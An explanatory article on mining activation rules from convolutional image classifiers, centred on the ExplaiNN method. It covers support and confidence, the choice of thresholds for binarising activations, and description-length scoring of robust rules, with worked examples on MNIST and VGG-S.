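# Using activation rules to find neurons shared across classes, class-specific neurons and local structure in convolutional networks

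## What an activation rule is and what it can reveal

An activation rule X → Y states that when the neurons in set X of a neural network are active, the neurons in set Y, which belong to a different layer, are usually active too. Researchers find such rules by running a trained network on many inputs, recording which neurons are active for each input, and searching the records for sets of neurons that tend to be active together. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) applied this method to image classifiers, using a search algorithm they named ExplaiNN. They reported that the rules distinguish visual traits shared by several classes from traits specific to one, that chains of rules show how layers combine information, and that rules in convolutional layers identify particular locations in the image.

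### Convolutional image classifiers

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one score per class, so a classifier that distinguishes the ten digits outputs ten scores. The layers between input and output each compute new numbers from those of the previous layer. Each of these computed numbers is a neuron.

The early layers are convolutional. In the lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, and a filter of 5 by 5 by 3 weights. At each position where the filter fits, the network multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 image values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. There are 28 such positions across and 28 down, and the 784 results, one per neuron, form an activation map. Six filters produce six maps, so the layer has 4,704 neurons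 but only six sets of weights. This matters for reading rules because each neuron depends on one small patch of the image, even though its filter is applied across the whole image.

The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. In the networks discussed here, this is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is therefore either above zero or at zero, which gives "on" and "off" a natural meaning. Fischer and colleagues set the threshold at zero for this reason, but they concede that this may discard information about the strength of an activation.

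Later convolutional layers apply their filters to the previous layer's maps, and pooling layers between them shrink the maps. First-layer filters often respond to edges at a certain angle or to colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last few layers are fully connected, which means each neuron takes a weighted sum over all the neurons in the preceding layer and so has no position in the image. The final layer holds the class scores, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

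Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and Li and colleagues date the takeover by transformers, an attention-based design, to 2021. Fischer and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left attention-based designs to future work.

### Head, tail, support and confidence

The left side of a rule, X, is its head and the right side, Y, its tail. A head may consist of class labels instead of neurons, because a label too is either on or off for a given image. Two numbers describe how well a rule fits the data. Write N for the number of images and n(S) for the number of images in which everything in the set S is on. Then

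support(X → Y) = n(X and Y together) / N

confidence(X → Y) = n(X and Y together) / n(X)

Support measures how much of the data the rule covers. Confidence measures how often the tail is on, given that the head is.

Suppose a digit classifier has processed six images, three of a 4 and three of a 9. Neurons A, B and C are in the last hidden layer, and D is in the layer before it. The values are invented.

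| Image | Label 4 | Label 9 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the rule {4} → {B}, label 4 is on in three images and B is on in two of those, so the support is 2/6 and the confidence is 2/3. For {9} → {C}, the support is 3/6 and the confidence is 3/3. B is never on for a 9 and C is never on for a 4, so both are candidates for class-specific neurons. A rule's tail can hold several neurons. For example, {4} → {A, B} also has confidence 2/3, since A and B are both on in images 1 and 2.

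Neuron A, by contrast, is on for all three 4s and two of the three 9s. A single rule can express this with both labels in its head, {4, 9}. Normally, that head would apply only where both labels are on. No image has both labels, so n(X) would be zero and the confidence undefined. The supplement to the ExplaiNN paper, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, instead lets a head of labels apply wherever any one of them is on. The head then covers all six images, and A is on in five of them, so the rule has confidence 5/6.

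The head covers every row of the table, so the confidence of 5/6 is just the frequency of A. Adding two images of a 1 would leave the confidence unchanged, because the head doesn't cover them. If A is off in both, it is on in 5 of 8 images overall, and the rule captures a difference between the 1s and the 4s and 9s. If A is on in both, it is on in 7 of 8 images overall, which is more often than among the 4s and 9s. A high confidence therefore means little unless we also know how common the tail is across all images.

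Rules between hidden neurons work the same way. A is on in five images and D is also on in four of them, so {A} → {D} has support 4/6 and confidence 4/5. The reverse rule, {D} → {A}, has the same support but a confidence of 4/4, because A is on every time D is. Joining {4 or 9} → {A} to {A} → {D} gives a rule chain from the class labels back to an earlier layer.

### Co-occurrence and cause

The arrow in a rule does not necessarily point from cause to effect. The network computes D first, then A, then the class scores, so a chain that starts at the labels runs against the order of computation, and A cannot have switched D on. Even the perfect confidence of {D} → {A} does not establish that D switches A on. The weight from D to A might be zero, or even negative, with A coming on because of other neurons that respond to the same pen stroke. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* cautions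 that association rules in general can indicate strong co-occurrence but do not necessarily imply causality. Finding out whether a neuron matters to a class takes an intervention such as ablation, which involves switching neurons or weights off and measuring what the network then gets wrong.

Some other work on networks uses stricter rules. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns on/off patterns in one hidden layer that imply a property of the output, such as the network predicting a certain class. A solver then tries to prove that the implication holds for every input in a defined region, and the tool narrows the region if the proof fails. An ExplaiNN rule has no such guarantee, because it summarises counts over one dataset, including exceptions. A different set of images could yield different rules.

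### Three questions about a classifier

Within those limits, activation rules can help answer three questions. The first is which neurons go with several classes and which go with only one. In the table, this distinction separates A from B and C. A real network can have hundreds of classes and thousands of neurons, too many for anyone to find the groups by eye.

Rule chains give evidence of how layers build on one another. To find these chains, Fischer and colleagues mined rules from the output layer to the last hidden layer, used the tails of those rules as heads for the next search, and repeated this until they reached a convolutional layer.

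Activation rules can also show whether convolutional layers keep spatially local information. The small table cannot illustrate this, because none of its neurons has a position. A convolutional layer would add one column for each filter at each position, and a tail could then consist of neighbouring positions in one part of a filter's map. The supplement reports such tails from a network trained on handwritten digits, including a group of positions covering the top left stroke that 4s and 9s share.

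### From shopping baskets to hidden layers

The method began in retail, where bar codes let shops store what each customer bought on each visit. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) presented an algorithm for finding regularities in such records. Its example of a rule is that 90% of transactions with bread and butter also include milk. For a neural network, images take the place of transactions and neurons take the place of goods, while the definitions of support and confidence stay the same. The paper's rules have a single item in the tail, while ExplaiNN allows a set.

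Agrawal and colleagues also suggested uses for the rules. A manager might ask for every rule with bagels in the head, to judge which products would be affected if the shop stopped selling bagels. Co-purchase records alone cannot settle that question because it is about an intervention, but people have been tempted to read rules causally since the technique began.

The number of possible rules has been a practical difficulty for almost as long. Each of d items can go in the head, in the tail or in neither, giving 3^d arrangements. Removing those with an empty head or an empty tail leaves 3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1. For six items, the number of columns in the table above, this comes to 602. *Association Analysis* gets the same figure for an example shop that stocks six goods. Requiring the head to lie in one layer and the tail in the next cuts the 602 to 28, but for two layers of realistic size the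 count still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Fischer and colleagues therefore look for a small set of rules that together describe the activations well. They judge a set by its description length, the number of bits needed to send the rules and then the data encoded using those rules.

Extracting rules from neural networks was by then an established field. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers, the earliest from 1988. The methods typically produce rules that link inputs to outputs, such as "if feature 1 is present, feature 2 is absent and feature 5 is present, then the class is A". Some methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs. Others, called decompositional, derive rules at each hidden neuron but then merge them into rules from input to output, so the final explanation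 omits the hidden layers. Several of the reviewed methods used association rule algorithms to search for rules.

*Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2015) had also applied pattern mining to convolutional activations. Li, Liu and colleagues cut images into patches, ran each patch through a network, and treated its activations in a fully connected layer as a set of items, like the contents of a shopping basket. They then searched for patterns that were frequent in one category of image and rare elsewhere, to find patches, such as a car wheel, that would help classify objects and scenes. Fischer and colleagues instead studied the network itself. Both sides of their rules refer to parts of the network, so the hidden layers remain in the explanation. This and the way they select rules are the main novelties of their work.

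### What rules add to saliency maps and pictures of single neurons

The most familiar tool for explaining an image classifier is the saliency map, which shades the pixels of one image according to how much they contributed to the network's decision. For a photograph of a dog, the map might highlight the muzzle. It does not show whether the muzzle matters in other photographs of the same breed or for other breeds, or which neurons are involved. Fischer and colleagues' main criticism of saliency methods is that they are confined to single samples and do not reveal structure across samples or classes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe attribution methods more broadly in similar terms, and add that most do not establish how the important features relate to one another. An activation rule, by contrast, summarises many images, and its head can include several classes.

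Another common tool is a picture of a single neuron, often a prototype, meaning an image synthesised to activate the neuron strongly. Such a picture does not show which neurons act together. One rule that ExplaiNN found links seven dog breeds, among them the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer of a network called VGG-S. Fischer and colleagues report that prototypes of the individual neurons gave little insight, whereas one prototype for all five showed the characteristic face of these breeds. They take such cases as support for the view that networks often spread a concept over several neurons. Rules would be useful even if every neuron could be interpreted alone, because someone would still have to find out which neurons activate together and for which classes, and thousands of neurons form far too many combinations to check by hand.

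Saliency methods still have some advantages over activation rules. A rule with confidence 0.8 fails on one in five of the images to which its head applies, so a method that examines a single image is better for understanding a particular misclassification. Some attribution methods also remove or alter part of the input and measure how the prediction changes. This is a local causal test, which counting co-occurrences can't provide.

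## Recording activations as a table of on and off

Rule mining needs a table like the invented one above. To build one for a real network, a researcher picks the network, a set of images and two layers, and then follows three steps:

1. Run each image through the network and save the output of every neuron in the two layers.
2. Replace each output with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and with 0 if it does not.
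3. Join the values of the two layers end to end, so that each image yields one row.

The table does not include the pixels or the network's weights, so the rules cannot recover anything discarded in step 2. Dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, is off during recording. Otherwise, the table would show some neurons as off even though the image had switched them on.

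### The networks recorded in 2021

Fischer and colleagues used three networks. They trained the smallest themselves on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network has two convolutional layers, with 20 3-by-3 filters in the first and 40 in the second, and uses 2-by-2 max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block of four. These layers are followed by a fully connected layer of 64 ReLU neurons and the ten class outputs. After 12 passes through the training images, the network classified 99% of the test images correctly. Fischer and colleagues mined rules from the ten labels to each of the two convolutional layers.

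The other two networks were already trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) introduced VGG-S in *Return of the Devil in the Details* under the name CNN-S. The S stands for slow, because training took three weeks on a single graphics card. Its input images are 224 by 224 pixels. Its five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 filters, and are followed by two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, FC6 and FC7, and then the 1,000 class outputs. Every layer except the output uses ReLU. A table that joins the labels to FC7 therefore has 5,096 columns, and one that joins FC7 to FC6 has 8,192. Fischer and colleagues used the third network, GoogLeNet, to check that rule mining also works on a different architecture, and they report only its rules between the labels and the last hidden layer.

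### One column per position or one per filter

In a fully connected layer, each neuron gets a column. For convolutional layers, Fischer and colleagues chose to give every position in a filter's map its own column, which keeps the location of each activation but makes the table very wide.

The width depends on padding, the border of zeros that some networks add around an image so that filters also fit at its edges. Fischer and colleagues used Keras but do not specify the padding of their MNIST network. The counts below assume no padding, which is the Keras default, and pooling after both convolutional layers.

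| Layer of the MNIST network | Positions per filter | Columns, one per position | Columns, one per filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 26 × 26 | 13,520 | 20 |
| The same after pooling | 13 × 13 | 3,380 | 20 |
| Second convolutional layer | 11 × 11 | 4,840 | 40 |
| The same after pooling | 5 × 5 | 1,000 | 40 |

The ten labels add ten more columns. With a one-pixel border, the two layers would have 15,680 and 7,840 neurons before pooling. Recording after pooling shrinks the table to about a quarter of its size. But a pooled value is on whenever any of the four values beneath it is on, so each column is on more often and corresponds to a less precise location.

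By the same arithmetic, the last convolutional layer of VGG-S has around 150,000 neurons before pooling. Fischer and colleagues report that ExplaiNN scales to several thousand neurons. Their published results for this layer show different groups of neurons for different filters.

The alternative is to use one column per filter, as the rule extraction method *ERIC* (2020) does. *ERIC* adds up the absolute values in a filter's map and compares the total with a threshold. This discards location. It also fails to separate a few strong outputs from many weak ones, because an output of 10 at one position gives the same total as outputs of 0.1 at a hundred positions. Taking the largest value in the map instead of the sum would avoid the second problem.

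Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested how discarding location affects performance in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*. They took a network with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet, and used the outputs of one layer at a time as input to a linear classifier for photographs from the PASCAL collection. They scored it by mean average precision, which reaches 100 when every image that contains an object ranks above every image that does not. Keeping only the largest value in each filter's map lowered the score for the fifth convolutional layer from 65.6 to 62.5, but raised the scores for the third and fourth layers by about three points. When the task was to locate objects in the photographs, the fifth layer's score fell from 47.6 to 25.4. Whole-filter columns may therefore be adequate for studying which filters go with which classes,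 but they are useless for studying local structure because the table contains no information about position.

### What a cut at zero loses

The next table shows two invented neurons, E and F, for three images of a 4 and three of a 9.

| Image | Digit | Output of E | Output of F | E on | F on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
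| 4 | 9 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The on/off columns for E and F are identical, and they match the earlier table's column for neuron A, which seemed to be shared by 4s and 9s. Yet E averages 4.83 on the 4s and 0.1 on the 9s, while F averages 0.3 on the 4s and 3.23 on the 9s. With a threshold of 1, E would be on only for 4s and F only for 9s. A threshold of zero can therefore make class-specific neurons look shared, which is a serious problem for a method meant to tell the two apart.

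It is harder to say how often this happens in real networks, but Agrawal, Girshick and Malik's experiments give some idea of how much information the strengths carry. They set every positive output to 1 and everything else to 0, then trained the linear classifier on the result. The score fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 in the last hidden layer, but from 65.6 to 60.8 in the fifth convolutional layer and from 25.1 to 17.7 in the first. If other networks behave similarly, binarising loses little information in the fully connected layers that supply most of the ImageNet rules, and more in the convolutional layers that supply the MNIST rules.

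The figure for the last layer is less reassuring when applied to rules. The classifier could use thousands of columns at once, so some could make up for what others had lost. A rule uses only a handful of neurons, so if two of them behave like E and F, there are too few others to make up for the loss.

How much information is lost by binarising activations also depends on the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes NeSyFOLD, a method that derives logical rules from the filters of the last convolutional layer (for example, that an image shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink). According to the overview, when the filters' activations are sparse, binarising loses less information and the rule set becomes smaller.

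### Neurons that are nearly always on

A threshold of zero counts even an output of 0.01 as on, and most neurons in early layers have outputs above zero. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik found that 87.5% of outputs in the first convolutional layer were positive, compared with 27.7% in the fifth and 21.6% in the last hidden layer.

A column that is almost always on carries little information. If it is on in a share p of the images, it carries

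H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per image. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.54 at p = 0.875 and only 0.14 at p = 0.98. A neuron that is on in 98% of images will also appear in the tail of a rule with a confidence of about 98% for almost any head.

In images of handwritten digits, for example, the blank background has the value 0. Wherever a first-layer filter covers only background, every product of weight and pixel is 0, so the neuron's output depends only on the added constant. If the constant is positive, the neuron is on over every blank patch, including those near the corners, where digits rarely reach. If the filter's weights are also mostly negative, a pen stroke switches the neuron off. This may explain a filter that Fischer and colleagues describe as a "negative" of the digit and whose rules cover the area around the strokes.

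Zero is an even worse threshold for activation functions whose outputs rarely equal zero. Fischer and colleagues point out that the older activation functions sigmoid and tanh are smoothed step functions, and so also suggest an on and an off state. But a sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so a threshold of zero would mark every neuron as on for every image, and 0.5 would be a more natural choice. GELU, which is common in transformers, gives small negative outputs for many negative inputs. A threshold of zero still separates positive outputs from negative ones, but a neuron recorded as off may be passing a nonzero value to the next layer.

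### Thresholds fitted to the data

One remedy is to give each column its own threshold. *ERIC* sets each filter's threshold to its average total over the training images. Using averages for single neurons would separate E from F, since their averages over the six images are 2.47 and 1.77. But whether a neuron counts as on would then depend on which images were averaged. With only the three 4s in the table, E's average would be 4.83, and E would count as off in images 1 and 3 even though its outputs there are 4.8 and 4.6.

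*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each pair of neuron and class. This suits finding neurons that identify a given class, but it is awkward for finding shared neurons because the same output could count as on for one class and off for another. Another approach counts a filter as on if it is among the k most active for the image, instead of using a fixed threshold. Every row then has exactly k filters on, even if the image activates all of them only faintly.

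The original 2019 version of the Prophecy tool used on/off patterns with a threshold at zero. Gopinath and colleagues have since extended it so that a condition can compare a neuron with any real number, such as "neuron 4 is above 0.7". A decision tree chooses the neurons and thresholds that best separate the outcomes of interest. In their MNIST examples, an on/off rule that fixes 15 neurons covers 18% of the 2s in the test images, while a rule with real-valued thresholds covers 78% of the 5s. These figures are not a fair comparison, because the rules concern different digits and the second rule uses the network's ten output neurons, where the class is much easier to read off.

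Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. They recorded 263,168 values per image from a layer normalisation step, which centres values on their mean, so zero is close to an average value there and isn't a natural boundary between on and off. They used the tool to find rules that distinguish images CLIP had classified correctly from those it had got wrong. Both rules they report use a threshold of −1.788 on the same neuron, which would have been hard to choose by hand.

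The test results cast doubt on their view that the rules are promising. The rule for correct classifications had no exceptions among the training images, but its precision on the test images was 67%. The published percentages imply that it covered 103 test images, 69 of which CLIP had classified correctly, and that the full test set held 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones. Labelling every test image correct would therefore also have given a precision of 67%. With 263,168 columns and only 348 training images, a search over all thresholds will find some that separate the two groups by luck. A cut at zero is crude, but it cannot be tuned to the data in this way.

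### Which labels and which images

The label columns can hold either the true class of each image or the class the network predicts. Suppose a network misclassifies a husky as a malamute. With predicted labels, the image counts towards the malamute rules, which suits someone who wants to know which neurons are associated with the network's decision. With true labels, it counts towards the husky rules, which then describe how the network responds to real huskies, including those it misclassifies.

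Fischer and colleagues do not say outright whether their labels are the true classes or the network's predictions. They cannot simply have applied the cut at zero to the output layer, because its softmax function makes every score positive, so every class would be on for every image. Their wording suggests that they used predictions. The supplement says that labels exclude one another because there is only "a single label as classification", and Fischer's (2022) doctoral thesis, *more than the sum of its parts*, describes the output neurons as "corresponding to class predictions". The choice hardly matters for MNIST, where the two kinds of label differ in only about 1% of test images. They differ more often on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, including many similar breeds of dog.

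Prophecy lets the user label images by predicted class or by whether the prediction was correct. A third setting labels correctly classified images by class and puts all the errors in a separate group, so that misclassified huskies do not blur the rules for either breed.

A rule contrasts a class only with the other images chosen for the table. Fischer and colleagues found the rule about the faces of seven dog breeds, described earlier, using only ImageNet's dog categories. The rule is therefore evidence that the five neurons distinguish these breeds from other dogs, but it does not show whether the same neurons also come on for cats or monkeys.

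## Choosing a small set of rules by description length

ExplaiNN records activations in a table of ones and zeros, then looks for the set of rules that gives the shortest description of the table, counting the rules themselves as part of that description. Listing every rule whose support and confidence exceed chosen thresholds would give far too many rules to read on most real tables.

### Why thresholds give too many rules

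Suppose ten neurons are on in every image of a 4. Then the rule from {4} to any nonempty subset of the ten has confidence 1, which gives 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 rules for one fact. Thirty such neurons would give more than a billion. Raising the confidence threshold makes the problem worse, because a rule with a shorter tail always has at least the confidence of the rule with the full tail. The long rule, which is the one worth reading, therefore drops out first.

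Fischer and Vreeken (2019), in *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them*, compared rule-mining methods on a table of 8,124 mushrooms with 119 yes/no attributes. Apriori, a standard algorithm for listing all rules above given thresholds, returned close to 10 million rules at 10% support and 90% confidence. Their own method GRAB, the predecessor of ExplaiNN, returned 65. In randomly filled tables of 10,000 rows and 100 columns, where there was nothing to find, GRAB found no rules, while two other methods, one based on significance tests, reported up to millions.

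*Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) reports that the problem persists and lists the usual remedies. These include restricting which items may appear in a rule, keeping only the k best rules, and keeping only closed itemsets, which are frequent sets with no frequent superset of the same support. Keeping only closed itemsets would reduce the 1,023 rules above to one, but only because the ten neurons are on in exactly the same images. If each neuron is off in a few different images, almost every subset has a slightly different support and is kept.

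These remedies still evaluate each rule or set separately. GRAB and ExplaiNN score the whole set of rules together, so a rule that repeats what another already covers does not improve the score.

### Measuring a rule set in bits

Galbrun (2020), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, illustrates the idea with a string that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times. A very short program can print this string. If the same letters are put in random order, no such program exists, and anyone passing the string on has to write it out in full.

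The minimum description length principle applies this to the choice of a model. Imagine a sender who has to transmit a table D to a receiver without losing anything. The sender first transmits a model M, in this case a set of rules, and then whatever the receiver still needs to rebuild the table. The best model is the one that minimises

L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

where L is a length in bits. Superfluous rules lengthen the first term and missed regularities lengthen the second. Nobody transmits anything in practice. As Galbrun explains, compression is only a tool for comparing models here, so fractions of a bit are allowed and only the differences between totals matter. Later rule miners use the same two-part length, including *Seqret* (2025) for sequences of events.

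To apply the principle, Fischer and colleagues needed a formula for each part. Their baseline has no real rules and treats every item, whether label or neuron, as independent of the rest. As before, N is the number of rows and n(I) the number in which item I is on. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sender has to pick out one of C(N, n(I)) possible sets of rows, which takes log₂ C(N, n(I)) bits. An item that is on in 2 of 4 rows costs log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and one that is always on costs nothing because there is only one possibility. The full baseline length is

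L(baseline) = Σ over items I of [log₂ C(N, n(I)) + Lpc(N)]

The second term is a charge for telling the receiver how often the item is on. It is called the parametric complexity:

Lpc(n) = log₂ Σ from k = 0 to n of C(n, k) (k/n)^k ((n − k)/n)^(n − k)

For 100 rows, encoding the count takes 3.72 bits. Strictly speaking, this is too low, since 3.72 bits are enough to distinguish only about 13 of the 101 possible counts. But this term is the same for each item with and without rules, so it cancels when two models are compared. Each rule adds a similar term, which is too low by only a few bits.

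A rule X → Y applies in the n(X) rows where its head is on, and holds in those where its tail is on as well. The receiver learns the head items first and so knows where the rule applies. The sender then only has to state in which of these rows it holds, and this fills in every tail item in those rows at once. Let r(I) be the number of rows in which item I is on but no rule has filled it in. Then

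L(D | M) = Σ over rules of log₂ C(n(X), n(X and Y)) + Σ over items of log₂ C(N, r(I))

This only works if the receiver never needs an item before it has arrived, so the rules must not form a cycle. Rules between two layers cannot form one, because all heads come from one layer and all tails from the other.

The rules have to be sent too. The length of one rule is

L(X → Y) = L_N(|X|) + L_N(|Y|) + L(X) + L(Y) + Lpc(n(X))

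The first two terms encode the sizes of the head and the tail with a standard code for whole numbers, L_N(z) = log₂ z + log₂ log₂ z + … + log₂ 2.865, which includes only the positive terms. L(X) and L(Y) are the numbers of bits needed to name the items. Each item takes −log₂ of its share of all the ones in the table, so common items take fewer bits. The length of the whole model also includes L_N of the number of rules and, as before, Lpc(N) for each item.

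### A worked example

The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, gives an example with a table of 100 rows and four items, A, B, C and D, which are unrelated to the neurons in the earlier tables. A is on in 40 rows, B in 35, C in 33 and D in 35. B and C are both on in 30 of the 40 rows where A is on, which suggests the rule A → BC.

| What the sender transmits | Bits without the rule | Bits with A → BC |
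|---|---|---|
| Rows where A is on | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| Which of A's 40 rows the rule holds in | – | 29.66 |
| Remaining rows where B is on | 89.82 (35 rows) | 26.17 (5 rows) |
| Remaining rows where C is on | 87.93 (33 rows) | 17.30 (3 rows) |
| Rows where D is on | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| Counts for the four items | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.14 |
| **Total** | **375.92** | **284.44** |

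The rule takes 13.14 bits: 1.52 for the size of the head, 2.52 for the size of the tail, 1.84, 2.03 and 2.12 to name A, B and C, and 3.11 for the number of rows in which it holds. The table contains 143 ones, 40 of which belong to A, so naming A takes −log₂(40/143) bits. Overall, the rule saves 91.48 bits. The main paper's formula also includes the number of rules, which the supplement's sum leaves out. Including it for one rule adds 1.52 bits, bringing the total to 285.96, and does not change the choice.

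By the same formulas, a tail with two items is better here than two rules with one item each. Suppose neither B nor C is ever on with A outside those 30 rows. Then A → B and A → C would each need 29.66 bits to state where they hold, even though they hold in the same rows. The total would be 321.09 bits, which is still well below the baseline but 36.65 bits more than with the joint rule, so the score favors grouping neurons that act together.

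### Which relations save bits

If A and D were unrelated, D would be on in about 14 of the 40 rows in which A is on. With the rule A → D, it would take 34.43 bits to state where the rule holds and 70.79 bits to encode the other 21 rows in which D is on. The total of 105.22 bits is more than the 89.82 needed without the rule, even before counting the bits needed to describe the rule itself, so the rule is left out.

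The score also rejects misleading rules that come from neurons nearly always on. Take a neuron that is on in 98 of 100 images, including 49 of the 50 images of some class. The rule from the class to the neuron has a confidence of 98%, but the baseline needs only 12.27 bits for this neuron. With the rule, stating where it holds takes 5.64 bits and listing the other 49 images where the neuron is on takes 96.32, for a total of 101.96 bits.

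That last figure is so high because the published formula places the leftover activations among all N rows, including those the rule has already filled in. As a result, a rule that captures a strong relation can fail to shorten the description. Suppose a neuron is on in all 50 images of a class and in 25 of the other 50. Encoding its activations takes log₂ C(100, 75) = 77.68 bits without the rule, and encoding the leftovers with the rule takes log₂ C(100, 25) bits, which is the same number. The rule saves nothing, and encoding the rule itself takes extra bits. A code that placed the 25 leftovers only among the 50 images outside the class would need 46.85 bits, saving about 31 before counting the bits for the rule. More data would not help the published formula, because the two lengths are equal for any number of images in these proportions.

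With ten equally common digits, if a neuron is on in more than 55% of all images, a rule for it with a single digit in its head cannot shorten the description, even if the neuron is on for every image of that digit. A rule with several digits in its head still can, if the neuron is on for nearly all of their images. In a network like the one Agrawal, Girshick and Malik measured, this bias should matter least in the last hidden layer and most in the first convolutional layer, where most neurons are on.

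Galbrun warns that designing a code for patterns leaves room to favour some kinds over others, which can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". The formula here favours relations involving neurons that are rarely active, a preference that may be desirable but comes from the code rather than the network.

### Rules that tolerate exceptions

So far, a rule applies only if its whole head is on, and holds only if its whole tail is also on. If the tail has five neurons, one weak output makes the rule fail for that image. Fischer and colleagues therefore use robust rules, which add two numbers, l and k. A robust rule applies if at least l of its head items are on, and holds if at least k of its tail items are also on. Setting l and k to the sizes of the head and the tail gives the strict rule. With l = 1, any one head item is enough for the rule to apply.

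A receiver who learns that a rule with k = 3 holds in some image knows that at least three tail neurons are on, but not which. Two error matrices supply the rest. One marks the tail neurons that are off in images where the rule holds, and the other marks those that are on in images where the rule applies but doesn't hold. If the rule holds in h images, and the two matrices contain e₁ and e₂ marks, they cost

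log₂ C(h × |Y|, e₁) + log₂ C((n(X) − h) × |Y|, e₂)

plus a few bits for the number of marks in each. The description stays exact, and a rule with many exceptions pays for them.

An invented example illustrates the savings. A head neuron is on in 40 of 100 images. Four tail neurons are all on in 20 of those 40. In another 16, exactly three of the four are on, and each tail neuron is off in four of these images. In the last 4, all four are off. They are also off in the 60 images where the head neuron is off.

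| How the sender describes the four tail neurons | Bits |
|---|---|
| No rule, each neuron on in 32 images | 347.5 |
| Strict rule, holds in 20 images | 236.6 |
| Robust rule with k = 3, holds in 36 images | 85.7 |

Of the 85.7 bits, 16.5 specify where the rule holds and 69.2 mark the 16 missing activations among 36 × 4 values. The counts for the matrices add between 6 and 7 bits. To choose k, the method computes the length for every value from 1 to the size of the tail and keeps the value that gives the shortest length. It can do this for each rule separately.

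GRAB already had error matrices for tails, but it required every item in a head to be on. A head with several class labels would then never apply, so the rule would lengthen the model without saving anything. ExplaiNN therefore always uses l = 1 when the head consists of classes. Between hidden layers it tries every l, because head neurons there can be on together and noise can switch one of them off.

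For a neuron P shared by the digits 4 and 9, one rule with both digits in its head can give a shorter description than two rules with single-label heads, {4} → {P} and {9} → {P}. Suppose there are 100 images of each digit and P is on in 90 of the 4s and 90 of the 9s. Encoding where the rules hold takes 90.38 bits with the joint rule and 87.95 with the two separate rules. But the second separate rule adds 3.04 bits for its sizes and 3.72 for its count, plus the bits needed to encode P again, which together outweigh the 2.4 bits saved on the data. The joint rule also makes it explicit that the neuron is shared.

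### How ExplaiNN searches

There are too many possible rule sets to find the best by trying them all. With the ten labels and 64 hidden neurons of the MNIST network, there are 2^74 (about 2 × 10^22) ways to choose a rule's head and tail, and any collection of these rules could be the model. ExplaiNN instead builds one model step by step, with no guarantee that it is the best.

1. It starts from the baseline, with no real rules.
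2. For each neuron in the tail layer, it works out the confidence of a rule from each single head item to that neuron. It keeps the items whose confidence is above a threshold θ, and sorts them from highest to lowest.
3. It tries the first item on the list as a head, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. It adds the version that saves the most bits, if any does.
4. It compares the resulting rules in pairs. If two heads differ by at most μ items, it tries merging the rules, with the two tails combined and with either the union or the intersection of the heads.
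5. It carries out the merges that save the most bits, provided their tails have no neuron in common, and goes back to step 4. It stops when no merge saves any.

Suppose neuron P has a confidence of 0.95 for 4s, 0.9 for 9s, 0.6 for 7s and under 0.3 for other digits, and θ is 0.5. The search tries only {4}, {4, 9} and {4, 9, 7} as heads, instead of all 1,023 possible sets of digits. Suppose it chooses {4, 9} → {P} and, for another neuron Q, {4, 9, 7} → {Q}. The heads differ by one digit, so with μ = 1 the search can combine the rules, and it includes 7 in the combined head only if that gives a shorter description length. With μ = 0, it would merge only rules with identical heads.

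Raising θ or lowering μ makes the search faster but can make the result worse. Fischer and colleagues say the widest search, with θ = 0 and a μ large enough to allow any merge, always gives the shortest description. They add that a higher θ and a lower μ also filter out rules of little interest to the user. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the values used for the published results, so anyone repeating the work has to choose their own.

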